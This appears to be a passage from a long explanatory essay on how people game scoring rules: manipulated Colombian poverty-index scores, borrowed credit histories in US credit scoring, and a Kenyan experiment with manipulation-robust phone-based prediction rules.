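The break at 47 does not show that anyone lied. The formula, for example, could produce more scores just below 47 than just above. Camacho and Conover checked this by counting how many of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score. The count is highest at a score of 50, with about 600 million combinations, and there is no break at 47 or anywhere else. This check unrealistically treats every combination as equally likely, but it does rule out the formula's arithmetic as the cause of the break.

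The economy is a more serious possible explanation. Colombia's GDP fell by 4.2% in 1999, and a recession makes people poorer, which would be a genuine change. To test this, Camacho and Conover used the index's formula to calculate what families in three national household surveys, from 1993, 1997 and 2003, would have scored. For a fair comparison, they kept only the kinds of neighborhood that the official data cover.

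The distribution of survey scores was smooth at 47 in all three years. The 1993 survey is especially useful because the government used it as a pilot for the index, and it had almost identical questions. No one could gain from lying in it, since Colombia did not yet use such answers to decide who got benefits. Its score distribution closely resembles that of the official scores from 1994. By 2003, the survey scores had risen as the economy grew, while the official scores had fallen and their distribution had developed a break at the cutoff.

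There was no survey in 1999, so the surveys could have missed a brief fall in incomes. But a recession would lower families' scores across the whole range, and it is hard to see why the effect would stop at the cutoff for health insurance. In 2003, unlike in 1993, a family that had hidden its refrigerator from the municipality's interviewer might also have hidden it from the survey's interviewer. This would make the surveys understate gaming, so it does not support the economic explanation.

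A third possibility is that the mix of households interviewed changed, either because municipalities got better at finding the poor or because poorer municipalities held their interviews later. The number of interviews in each class of neighborhood stayed fairly constant apart from the election peaks, with a slight rise after 2000 in the poorest class. Municipalities that held interviews later were not significantly poorer or richer than those that held them earlier. In one municipality with a sharp break after 1998, Camacho and Conover used the 1993 population census to compare the blocks where interviewers went before and after that year. The later blocks did not look worse off.

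These checks would miss an official who interviewed families honestly and then threw away the records of those that scored 48 or 49. That would also leave a gap above the cutoff, without any false answers. However, some of the answers are very hard to believe.

### Copied answers and close elections

An official who wanted to lower a family's score could have typed a new number over the real one. Camacho and Conover tested for this by recalculating every score from the recorded answers. The recalculated scores mostly matched the recorded ones and had the same break at 47, so in most places someone must have changed the answers instead. The exceptions included four municipalities in one state, which recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce, all below the cutoff.

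Camacho and Conover then looked for families whose scores on all four parts of the index (education, housing, utilities and demographics) exactly matched those of another family that the same municipality interviewed in the same month. They flagged the cases where such matches were most common, which covered about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with 50% of people in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. If interviews had been spread evenly over the ten years, only about 60% would have taken place after 1997.

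The scores in this group cluster between 35 and 47. Very poor families might account for some of the matches, since they own so little that their answers could be similar, but their scores would be at the bottom of the index.

One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. They lived in different neighborhoods, but their records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person. This is the clearest sign in the data that the cheating was organized from above, because neighbors copying each other could not have produced it and a supervisor could hardly have missed it. A density test at the cutoff of 47 would not detect it, because these scores are 16 points below the cutoff.

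If mayors were behind the cheating, it should be more common where they most needed votes. The draft compares the size of each municipality's break in the six months before a mayoral election with how close its previous race was. When competition was one standard deviation higher, the break was about 0.18 standard deviations larger. As a check, Camacho and Conover repeated the analysis for periods when no election was near and found no significant link.

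That contrast is less decisive than it sounds, partly because the main estimate rests on only 132 observations. For the same months one year before an election, the estimate is 0.07 with a standard error of 0.05, so a link almost as strong as the one before elections remains possible. The article's abstract does confirm that the break was larger where races were closer.

Evidence that outside scrutiny reduced cheating is even weaker. In the draft, municipalities with more community organizations or more newspaper readers had slightly smaller breaks, by about 0.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation of either measure. In the published appendix, the figures are 0.026 for community organizations and 0.035 for newspaper readers. The draft also found smaller breaks in larger municipalities and suggested that small municipalities tended to be more corrupt, but the relationship between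 municipality size and the break is no longer statistically significant in the published appendix.

Local governments had a financial motive as well as an electoral one. Miller, Pinto and Vera-Hernández (2013) point out in *Risk Protection, Service Use, and Health Outcomes under Colombia's Health Insurance Program* that the national government paid local governments a fixed amount for each resident they enrolled. A municipality could therefore gain from lower scores even when no election was near.

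This case doesn't fit the standard theory well, because the theory assumes that people change their own features at their own cost. Here an official often changed them, and some of the families may never have known. The relevant manipulation cost was the official's, and it could be very low per family, since one person with access to the files could alter thousands of answers. A government that estimated gaming from what it costs a family to hide a refrigerator would greatly underestimate it.

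### Gaming that leaves no break

The density test detects gaming only when someone can aim for a score just below the cutoff. McCrary distinguishes *complete manipulation*, where people fully control their score, from *partial manipulation*, where both they and chance affect it. A family that hides a few possessions without knowing the weights may land at 52, 46 or 39. If many families do this, the whole distribution moves down but stays smooth, so the test misses it.

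Something like this seems to have happened in Colombia alongside the bunching. Even in 1997, before any break appeared, the official scores were lower than the survey scores. This general downward shift is visible only when the two sources are compared. Miller, Pinto and Vera-Hernández interpret the shift as a sign of misreporting by households, and the bunching just below the cutoff as a sign of misreporting by interviewers or officials. That division is plausible but not certain, because an official who copies a sheet that scores 31 also adds to the general shift.

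The test also assumes that everyone who games the score moves it in the same direction. McCrary gives the example of teachers who grade an exam that decides who must attend summer school. Suppose they fail some students who just passed, because summer school would help them, and pass an equal number of students who just failed, because it would harm them. The two groups cancel out, so the distribution shows no break.

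A model may also have no single cutoff. A lender that sets a slightly different interest rate for every score gives all borrowers a reason to gain points, so they have no particular score to cluster around. Other systems have a cutoff that outsiders do not know. Many Colombian municipalities could not afford to enroll everyone who qualified and in practice used cutoffs below the official one. Miller and his coauthors had to estimate each municipality's cutoff separately.

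Even where the cutoff is known, failing to find a break is weak evidence that nobody gamed it, because a small dataset can easily pass the density test by having too few observations to reveal a break. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 tests for manipulation on data from 36 publications that relied on cutoffs, and in more than 44% of them could not rule out an upward jump of 50% at the cutoff.

Researchers can sometimes do without the manipulated scores altogether if they have a good comparison source. Miller and his coauthors wanted to know whether the insurance helped people, but they could not simply compare families on either side of 47 because officials had moved some of them across. Instead, they calculated new scores from independent household surveys to work out who should have qualified. This gave them a smaller sample and introduced some error, since the surveys took place after the official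 interviews and families' circumstances may have changed in between.

Using the surveys, Camacho and Conover make a "back of the envelope" estimate that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys, and the cost came to roughly 7% of the health and social security budget. They do not assume that all of this money was wasted, since lowering scores may have helped any people in need whom the index had wrongly excluded. But if officials chose people for their political connections, the money probably went to the wrong families.

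In 2003, Colombia began a second round with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. It also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Keeping the formula secret should reduce bunching because people can't aim at a cutoff. They can still hide a refrigerator, however, and Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documented manipulation by individuals in the second round. According to the Colombian foundation Karisma, later changes have led the system to use more data to profile people.

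## Credit scores and borrowed credit histories in the United States

An American can add years of good payments to a credit file without lying, because a card company will report them, whereas people in Colombia had to hide a possession or falsify an answer to lower their poverty scores.

An *authorized user* is someone whom a cardholder allows to use a card, but who has no legal duty to pay the bill. Becoming an authorized user just to improve one's own credit file is known as *piggybacking*. Card companies generally report the account's full history to the credit bureaus for both people. Experian's *What Is Piggybacking Credit?* explains that a new user on a ten-year-old card can have a credit report that shows ten years of activity on that card. The user's score may drop if the cardholder falls behind on payments. Some card companies don't report authorized users at all.

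Score makers could stop this by ignoring such accounts, but a 1975 rule is an obstacle. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, trace the rule to complaints from women who could not get credit because card companies had reported the couple's joint accounts only in the husband's name. The Federal Reserve Board responded in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If an authorized user is married to the cardholder, the card company must report the account for both spouses, and a lender that looks at credit histories must consider the account when it is available. The Board reasoned that a wife who used the card was often as responsible for its payment record as her husband was.

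The regulation protects only spouses. But card companies report every authorized user without saying which ones are married to the cardholder, so a lender cannot tell a spouse from a nephew or a stranger. To be sure of complying, the lender may have to count authorized-user accounts for everyone.

In 2007, companies began to sell this status. For a fee, the company finds a cardholder with a good account who will add the customer in return for a share of the money. The customer receives neither the card nor its number, so the cardholder runs little risk. Avery and colleagues noted in 2010 that the Federal Trade Commission had taken no action against these companies. Max Blumenfeld, co-founder of the fraud-detection company SentiLink, has since counted at least 112 significant marketplaces and brokers, and estimates that the average customer buys two accounts. SentiLink has a commercial interest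 in lenders taking the problem seriously.

### Who gains from an added account

Avery and colleagues studied about 300,000 credit records from June 2003, updated at the end of 2004. They could not use a commercial score, so they used a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate one. Its scores are percentiles (25% of the sample scored 25 or less), so a point on this scale is not the same as a FICO point.

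Among the 232,467 people with enough information for a score, 35% had at least one authorized-user account. These accounts raised their scores by an average of 0.49 points, and the median effect was zero. Most of these people already had many accounts of their own, so another one made little difference.

The researchers added an imaginary card to every file to see what a buyer might gain. The card dated from March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. Only about a tenth of real accounts were as old, or had as high a limit, so the results are close to the most anyone could gain. The gain averaged 6.9 points but varied greatly with how much was already in the file.

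| Person's own credit file | Average score before | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest account less than two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 |
| Two or fewer accounts | 44.6 | 19.4 |
| Three to five accounts | 42.8 | 9.6 |
| Six to ten accounts | 48.1 | 6.0 |
| More than ten accounts | 53.7 | 3.5 |

More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up to the next category, near-prime, and more than a third of near-prime borrowers became prime. However, only 7.9% of subprime borrowers with two or more recent delinquencies reached near-prime. The companies that sell these accounts market them to people with poor credit histories, but people with hardly any history would gain the most.

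The researchers then rebuilt the model without authorized-user accounts and checked how well each version predicted repayment on newly opened accounts. One of their measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap, at any score, between the percentage of bad borrowers below that score and the percentage of good borrowers below it. It was 57.1 with the authorized-user accounts and 57.0 without them. Predictive power generally fell more for people with few accounts or short histories, about whom a lender knows least.

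These accounts therefore carried some information, but not much. The data come from before the paid trade began, when most authorized users were presumably relatives, so the study is a useful baseline. It cannot show whether the accounts still helped prediction once strangers could buy them, and Avery and colleagues thought it difficult or impossible to identify the buyers in credit bureau data.

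By 2010, VantageScore, a rival to FICO, had responded by leaving authorized-user accounts out of its scores. FICO had traditionally treated these accounts like a person's own, but by then it had revised its model to give them less weight. The pressure to respond came partly from a report by the rating agency Fitch, which had found such accounts in the files of high-scoring borrowers who defaulted on their mortgages.

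Another option would be to work out who is really a couple, which researchers at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, have tried for a different purpose. The CFPB's *Debt Burdens Among Credit-Linked Consumers in the United States* (2026) treats two people as linked if they share a credit account, live in the same census tract and are no more than ten years apart in age. The age limit is meant to exclude parents who add their grown children to a card but otherwise keep separate finances. It also excludes married couples with a larger age gap, so a lender that ignored everyone who failed this test would overlook some of the spouses Regulation B was written for.

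### An equal-score test

Comparing the default rates of people with and without authorized-user accounts would not show whether these accounts mislead lenders, because the people who had them were better risks to begin with. In the 2003 data, people with the accounts had an average VantageScore of 784, compared with 729 for everyone else. VantageScore ignored authorized-user accounts, so the difference came entirely from the rest of their files.

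A fairer comparison is between people with the same score. If a score of 680 means the same thing however a person got it, people who reached it with the help of a borrowed history should default at about the same rate as others with that score. If they default more often, the history raised their scores by more than it should have.

In a study described by Money (2026), researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison analyzed 16 years of credit data on young adults who had been authorized users on family members' cards. About 16% of 21-year-olds have this status, nearly double the share in 2010. Being an authorized user raised young adults' credit scores by 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been on the card. They were also 2.7 percentage points more likely than people without this help to be approved for a car loan, and 2.9 percentage points more likely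 to get a mortgage.

People with borrowed credit histories turned out to be riskier than their scores suggested. They were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than people who had the same initial score but no borrowed history. For those with long borrowed histories, the gap was 1.7 to 1.9 points. Their scores fell over the next few years, but many had already received loans by then.

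The size of these gaps is hard to judge without the underlying default rates, which Money does not give. A gap of 0.8 points would be large if 2% of the comparison group fell behind and modest if 10% did. The pattern is more persuasive than the size, because people who had borrowed more history had a larger gap, as we would expect if the borrowed history caused the error. This evidence is not conclusive, since families who add a child at 13 may differ from those who wait until the child is 20.

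Children whose parents shared a good credit card with them defaulted more often than others with the same score, even though their family background would probably make them default less. Ghent and Kudlyak (2016), in *Intergenerational Linkages in Household Credit*, found that parents' credit characteristics were correlated with their children's later credit scores and defaults. Parents with a good card to share may also be able to help with a missed payment.

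The test shows whether a score rose by more than it should have, but even if it did, the borrower may still have become less risky. Suppose that 9% of people with a score of 650 default, compared with 7% of those with a score of 680, and that a borrowed history moves a group from 650 to 680. If 9% of the group still default, the rise was all gaming. If 7% do, it was fully justified. If 8% do, the group is safer than it was before but riskier than others with a 680. Because 8% is halfway between the two rates, roughly half of the rise was gaming.

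Scores can also affect defaults directly. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, studied a 14-day cutoff that determines whether a score counts an additional credit inquiry (a lender's request to see someone's file). Counting the additional inquiry lowered scores by an average of five points. This raised defaults by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people who already had serious negative marks on their files, but had no effect on people with clean records.

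The equal-score test avoids most of this problem, because both groups start with the same score and so should get similar terms. But if a parent later removes a child from the card, the child's score may drop, the next loan may cost more, and the extra cost may cause a default. That default would count against the original score in the test. Duarte and Fonseca's results suggest that this is a minor concern here, since most young borrowers have probably not had time to acquire serious negative marks.

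The Rice and Wisconsin findings can be reconciled with the Federal Reserve's finding that including authorized-user accounts slightly improved prediction, because an account can be informative and still receive too much weight. A mother's spotless card may help predict whether her son will repay his debts, but much less than a spotless card of his own would. This supports FICO's decision to give these accounts less weight rather than none, though it does not establish the right weight. Avery and colleagues suggested research on models that treat authorized-user accounts differently from a person's own accounts, but did not test one.

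### When changing a feature changes the outcome

A lender can't use the equal-score test until loans have gone bad, but it would rather know in advance which changes to a credit file will make people more likely to repay. Miller and colleagues count a change to a feature as improvement only if it causes a better outcome.

Consider three things a borrower might do before applying for a loan.

A borrower might pay to be added as an authorized user on a stranger's credit card, so that the card's history appears on her own credit record. A long record of payments normally predicts repayment because it reflects a person's income and habits. Paying to be added to the card is gaming because it changes her record without changing her income or habits.

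She might use $3,000 of savings to pay down a card the week before she applies. This is harder to classify, because she now owes less and will pay less interest, but she also has $3,000 less for an emergency. Whether this makes her more likely to repay depends on which effect matters more, and on whether she runs the balance up again after she gets the loan.

Or she might pay all her bills on time for several years. This looks most like improvement, because the feature records the kind of behavior the lender wants to predict. But her record might only show that she was always well organized. To find out whether people can become better borrowers by changing their habits, we need evidence of what happens when something prompts them to change.

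Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman's *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* reports a trial with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers. The treatment group received messages saying that their FICO score was available to view, which reduced late payments and raised scores. Because the researchers chose at random who got the messages, the difference cannot be explained by the recipients having been more careful all along. This appears to be the research that FICO cited when it explained the national rise in scores.

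In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues encouraged a random group of people to get credit-builder loans, which people take out mainly to create a record of regular payments. On average the loans had no effect on credit scores, and they caused some borrowers to fall behind on debts they already had. Even a small extra monthly payment was apparently too much for many people. A rule that rewards on-time payments may therefore lead some people to pay their existing bills more reliably and others to take on debt they cannot afford.

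Miller and colleagues express the effect of a whole decision rule in one formula. Let Y be the quality the lender cares about, such as the chance of repayment, and let f be the rule:

I(f) = average Y after people respond to f − average Y without that response

They say a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is greater than zero, and gaming otherwise. Because I(f) is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if most people who respond to it are gaming. Suppose 100 applicants respond to a rule. Sixty buy borrowed histories, which doesn't change their chance of repaying, and 40 pay off debt, which raises their chance from 90% to 94%. The average chance of repaying rises by 1.6 percentage points, so the rule counts as encouraging improvement.

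It would be convenient if a lender could encourage improvement simply by using only features that cause repayment. But Miller and colleagues show that a rule can also do so by using a feature that is only a symptom. Suppose that having spare income makes people more able to repay, and that being able to repay gives them a better payment record. The lender rewards only the record. Let x be the increase in a borrower's spare income and z the improvement in her record, and suppose that these changes cost her

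½x² − ½xz + ⅝z²

The minus sign in the middle means that working on both together takes less effort than working on them separately, perhaps because bills are easier to pay on time with money to spare. If each unit of z is worth 1 to her and she changes only her record, her best choice is z = 0.8, for a net gain of 0.4. If she also raises her spare income by 0.5, she can reach z = 1 for a net gain of 0.5. She therefore raises her spare income, although the lender never looks at it, and becomes more able to repay. With a plus sign in the middle, the same rule would lead her to neglect her income and become less able to repay.

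A lender therefore has to know what causes repayment and how difficult or expensive each feature is to change. Its past data can't show whether old accounts cause repayment, because the two will be correlated either way. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes, because anyone with a reliable method for designing such rules could use it repeatedly to work out which variables cause which. Suppose borrowers can change only the age of their accounts. A rule that improves repayment then exists if and only if account age affects repayment, so a method that always found such a rule when one existed would also show whether account age has an effect.

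### Rules that reward improvement

A lender that knows people are improving should respond very differently from one that faces gaming. In the earlier example, where applicants could fake a point for $10, the lender had to raise its cutoff from 600 to 650 to keep out bad borrowers. Now suppose that each $10 buys a real reduction in risk. Applicants who start between 550 and 599 become good borrowers by the time they reach 600, and the lender gains 500 sound customers. If it raises the cutoff to 650 anyway, those people will not try to reach it, because doing so would cost them more than approval is worth to them.

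In their 2026 paper on linear rules, Shrivastava and colleagues allow for this possibility by letting people's responses change their true outcomes. Earlier work had different aims. Miller and colleagues describe Haghtalab and colleagues (2020) as looking for rules that produce the most improvement across a population, while Khajehnejad and colleagues (2019) looked for rules that are best for the institution when people both improve and game the rules.

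Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2019) instead asked how a rule can steer people toward a particular kind of effort. Here is a simple version. Suppose a borrower has some money to spend on raising her score. Every $100 that she spends on moving debt out of sight improves her card utilization by 3 units. Every $100 that she spends on paying debt off improves her utilization by 2 units and her payment record by 1. If the score gives utilization a weight of u and payment records a weight of p, then $100 earns her

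- 3u points if she hides debt
- 2u + p points if she pays it off

She will pay off debt whenever p is greater than u. The lender can keep using utilization, even though people can game it, as long as it gives payment records more weight. But it must already know that paying off debt makes people better borrowers and hiding it does not. Miller and colleagues make the same point about Kleinberg and Raghavan's method, which assumes that whoever designs the rule knows which kinds of effort lead to improvement.

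A score maker may also have little reason to want borrowers to improve. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that for people with serious negative marks, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. They show that a score maker would want to reduce these defaults if it aimed to forecast accurately, but not if it aimed to separate people who default from people who don't. Under the second goal, a low score that causes a default counts as a success. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a common way to judge credit scores, measures this separation.

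Default rates probably explain why the result about forecasts differs from the earlier example of a bank whose most accurate model pushed risky borrowers further toward default. In that example, about 70% of risky borrowers defaulted, so raising the rate made their behavior more predictable. Among most real borrowers the rate is far below half, so raising it makes their behavior harder to predict.

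### Borrowed histories that correct a mistake

Gaming can correct lending errors as well as cause them. Suppose a woman has had a steady job for six years and always paid her rent, but has never borrowed money. Because she has almost no credit file, a lender wrongly refuses her. Her aunt then adds her to an old credit card account, and the next lender approves her. Being added to the account does not make her more likely to repay, so it is gaming by the causal definition, but it leads the second lender to the right decision.

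*Becoming Credit Visible*, a study of more than a million adults who acquired a credit record for the first time, found that almost 80% did so before age 25. Lenders have little other information about people that young, which may be why authorized-user accounts helped prediction most for people with thin files. Regulation B itself began as a correction for wives whose good records the credit bureaus did not have.

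The legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky (2018) distinguish gaming from improvement much as Miller and colleagues do, and argue that some gaming is legitimate. Burrell and colleagues (2019) go further by arguing, in Miller and colleagues' summary, that gaming can give people some control over the rules used to judge them, and that this can be legitimate whether or not anyone improves.

This argument seems right about the woman with the steady job, but it is less convincing as a defense of borrowed histories in general. The Rice and Wisconsin study suggests that among young adults, borrowed histories more often hide a risky borrower than reveal a sound one. A lender that sees only the score cannot tell her from a risky borrower whose score is higher because of an aunt's card.

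Access to these corrections is also unequal. In the 2003 data, 39.5% of white people had an authorized-user account, compared with 19.9% of black people. These accounts lowered black people's scores by an average of 0.24 points and raised white people's by 0.47. But in the simulation, the imaginary high-quality card raised black people's scores more, by 7.5 points compared with 5.5 for white people.

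It is awkward to approve of families who share cards while condemning companies that sell access to strangers' cards. If a son keeps his finances separate from his mother's, a lender can learn more about him from her card than from a stranger's, but being added to either card doesn't make him more likely to repay. The companies do at least serve people whose relatives have no good card to share, if those people can pay the fee.

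The Rice and Wisconsin researchers estimate that a 30-point advantage saves a borrower about $13,265 in interest on a 30-year mortgage of $350,000. If lenders cover the extra defaults by charging more at every score, young people who reached the same score on their own will pay for part of that saving.

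## A field experiment in Kenya on manipulating a phone-based score

A lender learns that borrowed credit histories have misled it only after the loans go bad. To allow for gaming in advance, it would need to know how much people will change each feature when they gain by doing so. Most of the theory assumes values for these responses. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured them by paying people in Nairobi to change how they used their phones.

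The experiment imitated digital credit, where an app records how an applicant uses her phone and a model turns the record into a credit score. The paper cites an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan at the time. It also cites a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent months studying one lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards and then took $30,000 in a single day.

### An app that paid people for what it inferred

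The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi, to build an app that ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features, such as calls, texts, battery level and location. They recruited 1,557 adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to the center. Bjorkegren and Blumenstock registered the trial with a start date of 1 July 2019, and the last challenges ran in January 2020.

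Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans. Instead, the app paid people according to a model's prediction of a personal characteristic, such as income or performance on an intelligence test. As with a loan, people gained if the model put them in a favorable category, whether or not they belonged there.

Each Wednesday, participants could accept a challenge for the coming week. There were three kinds:

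- In a control week, the payment was the same whatever people did with their phones.
- In a simple challenge, it depended on one behavior, for example 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call.
- In a complex challenge, it depended on a prediction, for example up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the person was a high earner.

A shilling was worth about one US cent. Challenges paid between 50 and 1,000 shillings, though the maximum was 250 until October 2019. The average weekly payout was similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya, about $4.80.

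The complex challenges came last and tested the finished decision rules. The experiment randomized which characteristic the app would predict, whether it used an ordinary rule or one designed to withstand gaming, and whether the participant saw the formula. Participants who saw the formula also got a calculator with sliders that showed how much they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts.

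### What it costs to change a behavior

The researchers used the simple challenges to measure manipulation costs. For each behavior, they drew the reward at random from six amounts, two of them negative, so some people lost money for each text they sent. A holiday or a change in phone prices would affect people with high and low rewards alike, so any systematic difference in their behavior comes from the reward.

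To turn these differences into costs, Björkegren and colleagues assume that each further change is harder than the last. Suppose a woman would naturally make x₀ calls a week and earns β cents for each call. If she makes x calls instead, the change costs her ½c(x − x₀)², where c measures how hard calls are to change. She chooses x to maximize

βx − ½c(x − x₀)²

and stops when one more call would cost her as much as it pays, which gives

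x* = x₀ + β/c

Doubling the reward doubles the change. With many features, the formula becomes x* = x₀ + C⁻¹β, where β lists the rewards and C is a table of costs that can also show whether changing one behavior makes another easier. The researchers set those cross-effects to zero because most of the estimates were too imprecise to use, although a few were clear. For instance, paying people for missed incoming calls also made them send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call.

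The American Economic Association hosts an online appendix, dated August 2026, that lists the costs of all the behaviors. The values of c below are from Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), and the last column shows the formula's result for a reward of one cent.

| Behavior | Cost c | Predicted weekly change for a one-cent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
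| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Variation in texts sent from one weekday to another | 28.15 | 0.04 |

Texts are much easier to change than calls, which makes sense because they are cheaper. Outgoing contact is easier to change than incoming contact, since a person can make a call without anyone's help. This difference is large for calls but tiny for texts, presumably because sending texts prompts replies. Simple totals and averages are generally easier to change than measures of variation, but that comparison is loose because adding one text to a weekly total and adding one unit to a measure of variation are different kinds of change.

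The largest cost estimates in the appendix are imprecise. The estimate for lengthening the average evening call by a second was 19 in January 2020 and 19,761 in the final analysis. The statistical method pushes a cost upward when the data show little response, so both figures mainly indicate that people offered a few dollars did not visibly change their average evening call length within a week. They might change it if they had more time or more to gain.

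People also differed in how easily they could change their behavior. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier on average. Taking all differences together, a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as a person at the 10th.

Few lenders could run an experiment like this, so the researchers also asked 158 online workers and 13 experts to guess the results. Both groups generally thought behavior would be easier to change than it was. One worker said that if every second on the phone paid more than it cost, he would call a friend and leave the line open all day. The correlation between the guessed and measured costs of changing behavior was only 0.30. In simulations, a rule based on the guesses still captured most of the available improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

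### A rule fitted to the behavior it will provoke

A weight in a decision rule works like a reward. A rule that adds half a cent to the payment for every call gives people the same incentive as a challenge that pays half a cent per call. Researchers can therefore use the costs estimated from the simple challenges to predict how people will respond to a rule nobody has tried.

An ordinary linear rule has a starting value α and a weight β on each feature. It minimizes the average squared error on people's natural behavior:

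average of (y − α − βx₀)²

Here y is the payment the researchers would make if they knew the person's true characteristic. The *strategy-robust* rule minimizes the error on the behavior that the rule itself will bring about:

average of (y − α − β(x₀ + C⁻¹β))²

The weights now appear twice because they turn behavior into a prediction and also change that behavior. This solves the general game in which the decision-maker moves first, using measured rather than assumed costs.

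As an invented example, suppose that y equals 1.4 times feature A plus feature B. The two features are unrelated, and each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Half of the people never game, and which half a person falls in is unrelated to A or B. For the other half, c is 0.5 for A and 4 for B, so A is eight times as easy to fake.

| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Average squared error if nobody games | Average squared error if half do |
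|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0 | 8.69 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Under the ordinary rule, each gamer raises A by 2.8 and B by 0.25, which adds 4.17 to her prediction. The decision-maker could subtract the average inflation from everyone, but the error would still be 4.35, because predictions would remain too high for gamers and become too low for everyone else. The strategy-robust rule puts more weight on B, although A is the better predictor on honest data, and subtracts 0.55 from everyone. It is less accurate than the ordinary rule if nobody games and about ten times as accurate if half of the people do.

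Gaming does damage in this example because some people are better at it than others. If everyone gamed equally well, the decision-maker could subtract the inflation, as in Gamba and Hennessy's case. Gaming can even reduce the model's error if the people it is meant to identify are better at gaming. In one of the appendix's simulations of this situation, gaming lowered an ordinary rule's squared error from 24.6 to 20.5. The strategy-robust rule used almost the same weights but a lower starting value, and its error was 10.4.

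The ordinary rules in the experiment used LASSO, a standard method that shrinks weights and drops less useful features to avoid fitting noise. LASSO does not protect against gaming. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues with the same eightfold difference in how hard the features were to fake, LASSO first dropped the harder one, because it predicted less well on data without manipulation.

The adjustment was more modest in the actual rules for guessing income. The ordinary rule added 0.63 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the weight on calls (0.54 cents) but cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents. It ignored texts received and instead subtracted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, a count that is somewhat harder to change.

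### How the two rules performed

The researchers measured a rule's error as the typical gap between its payments and what people should have received, given their true characteristics. The figures below are averages over eight characteristics, including income, intelligence, marital status and technical skill.

| Rule | Typical error when people did not see the formula | Typical error when they did |
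|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

When people could see the formula, the strategy-robust rule's error was 11% lower, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily be due to chance. When the formula was secret, the two rules did about equally well.

A server failure during the experiment lost most of a week's data, which the researchers excluded. Until the last week, a coding error also slightly distorted how the strategy-robust rules allowed for differences between people. The researchers estimate in the appendix that the median rule in use still achieved 90% of the improvement that the corrected version would have.

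The choice of characteristics is a bigger reason for caution. Björkegren and colleagues favored those for which the two methods gave clearly different rules, a criterion that was not in their original plan. They acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to gaming. The 11% is therefore probably more than a lender should expect for a characteristic chosen without regard to gaming.

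The phone data also explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so most of the typical prediction error would have existed without any gaming. A lender with better data would start from a smaller error, so the same amount of gaming would raise it by a larger percentage.

Simpler remedies, such as excluding the features that are easiest to fake, might do nearly as well. In simulations based on the measured costs, the researchers limited an ordinary rule to the harder half of the features. If people knew the formula for income, this rule's error would be $3.60, compared with $3.59 for the strategy-robust rule and $3.88 for an unrestricted ordinary rule. For intelligence, excluding features did not help, although all three rules were within two cents of each other. Choosing which features to exclude still requires some idea of how hard each one is to fake.

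Another remedy is to keep retraining the rule. In the simulations, an ordinary rule performed almost as well as the strategy-robust one after about four rounds of retraining, then got worse. The decline was small when predicting income, but when predicting intelligence the rule eventually did worse than before any retraining.

### Secrecy and disclosure

Showing people the ordinary rule's formula raised its error by 23%. Switching to the strategy-robust rule and disclosing its formula raised the error by only 9.3% compared with the secret ordinary rule, which a lender would probably have been using. Disclosure raised the strategy-robust rule's own error by 11%.

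These figures replace the better-known ones from a July 2023 draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*. In that draft, disclosure reduced the ordinary rule's performance by 17% and the strategy-robust rule's by 6%, and moving from secret to disclosed rules in equilibrium reduced performance by less than 8%.

The harm from disclosure is less certain than the advantage of the strategy-robust rule. As a check, the researchers left out everyone who had earlier taken a simple challenge involving a behavior in the formula they now faced. When people saw the formula, the strategy-robust rule still had a lower error than the ordinary rule, at $4.11 compared with $4.68. But disclosure no longer seemed to make the ordinary rule worse, since its error was $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed. The $5.12 figure has a standard error of 45 cents, so this does not show that disclosure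 helps, but it suggests that the 23% figure depends a good deal on who is in the sample.

Keeping the formula secret seems to have worked mainly by making people guess wrong. When people could see the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behavior across all the complex challenges were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% when they could not. People who tried to look like high earners without seeing the formula made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what it rewarded, though these changes were not statistically significant. They may have been responding to a rule they had imagined, like the job applicants who tried to sound analytical for an AI.

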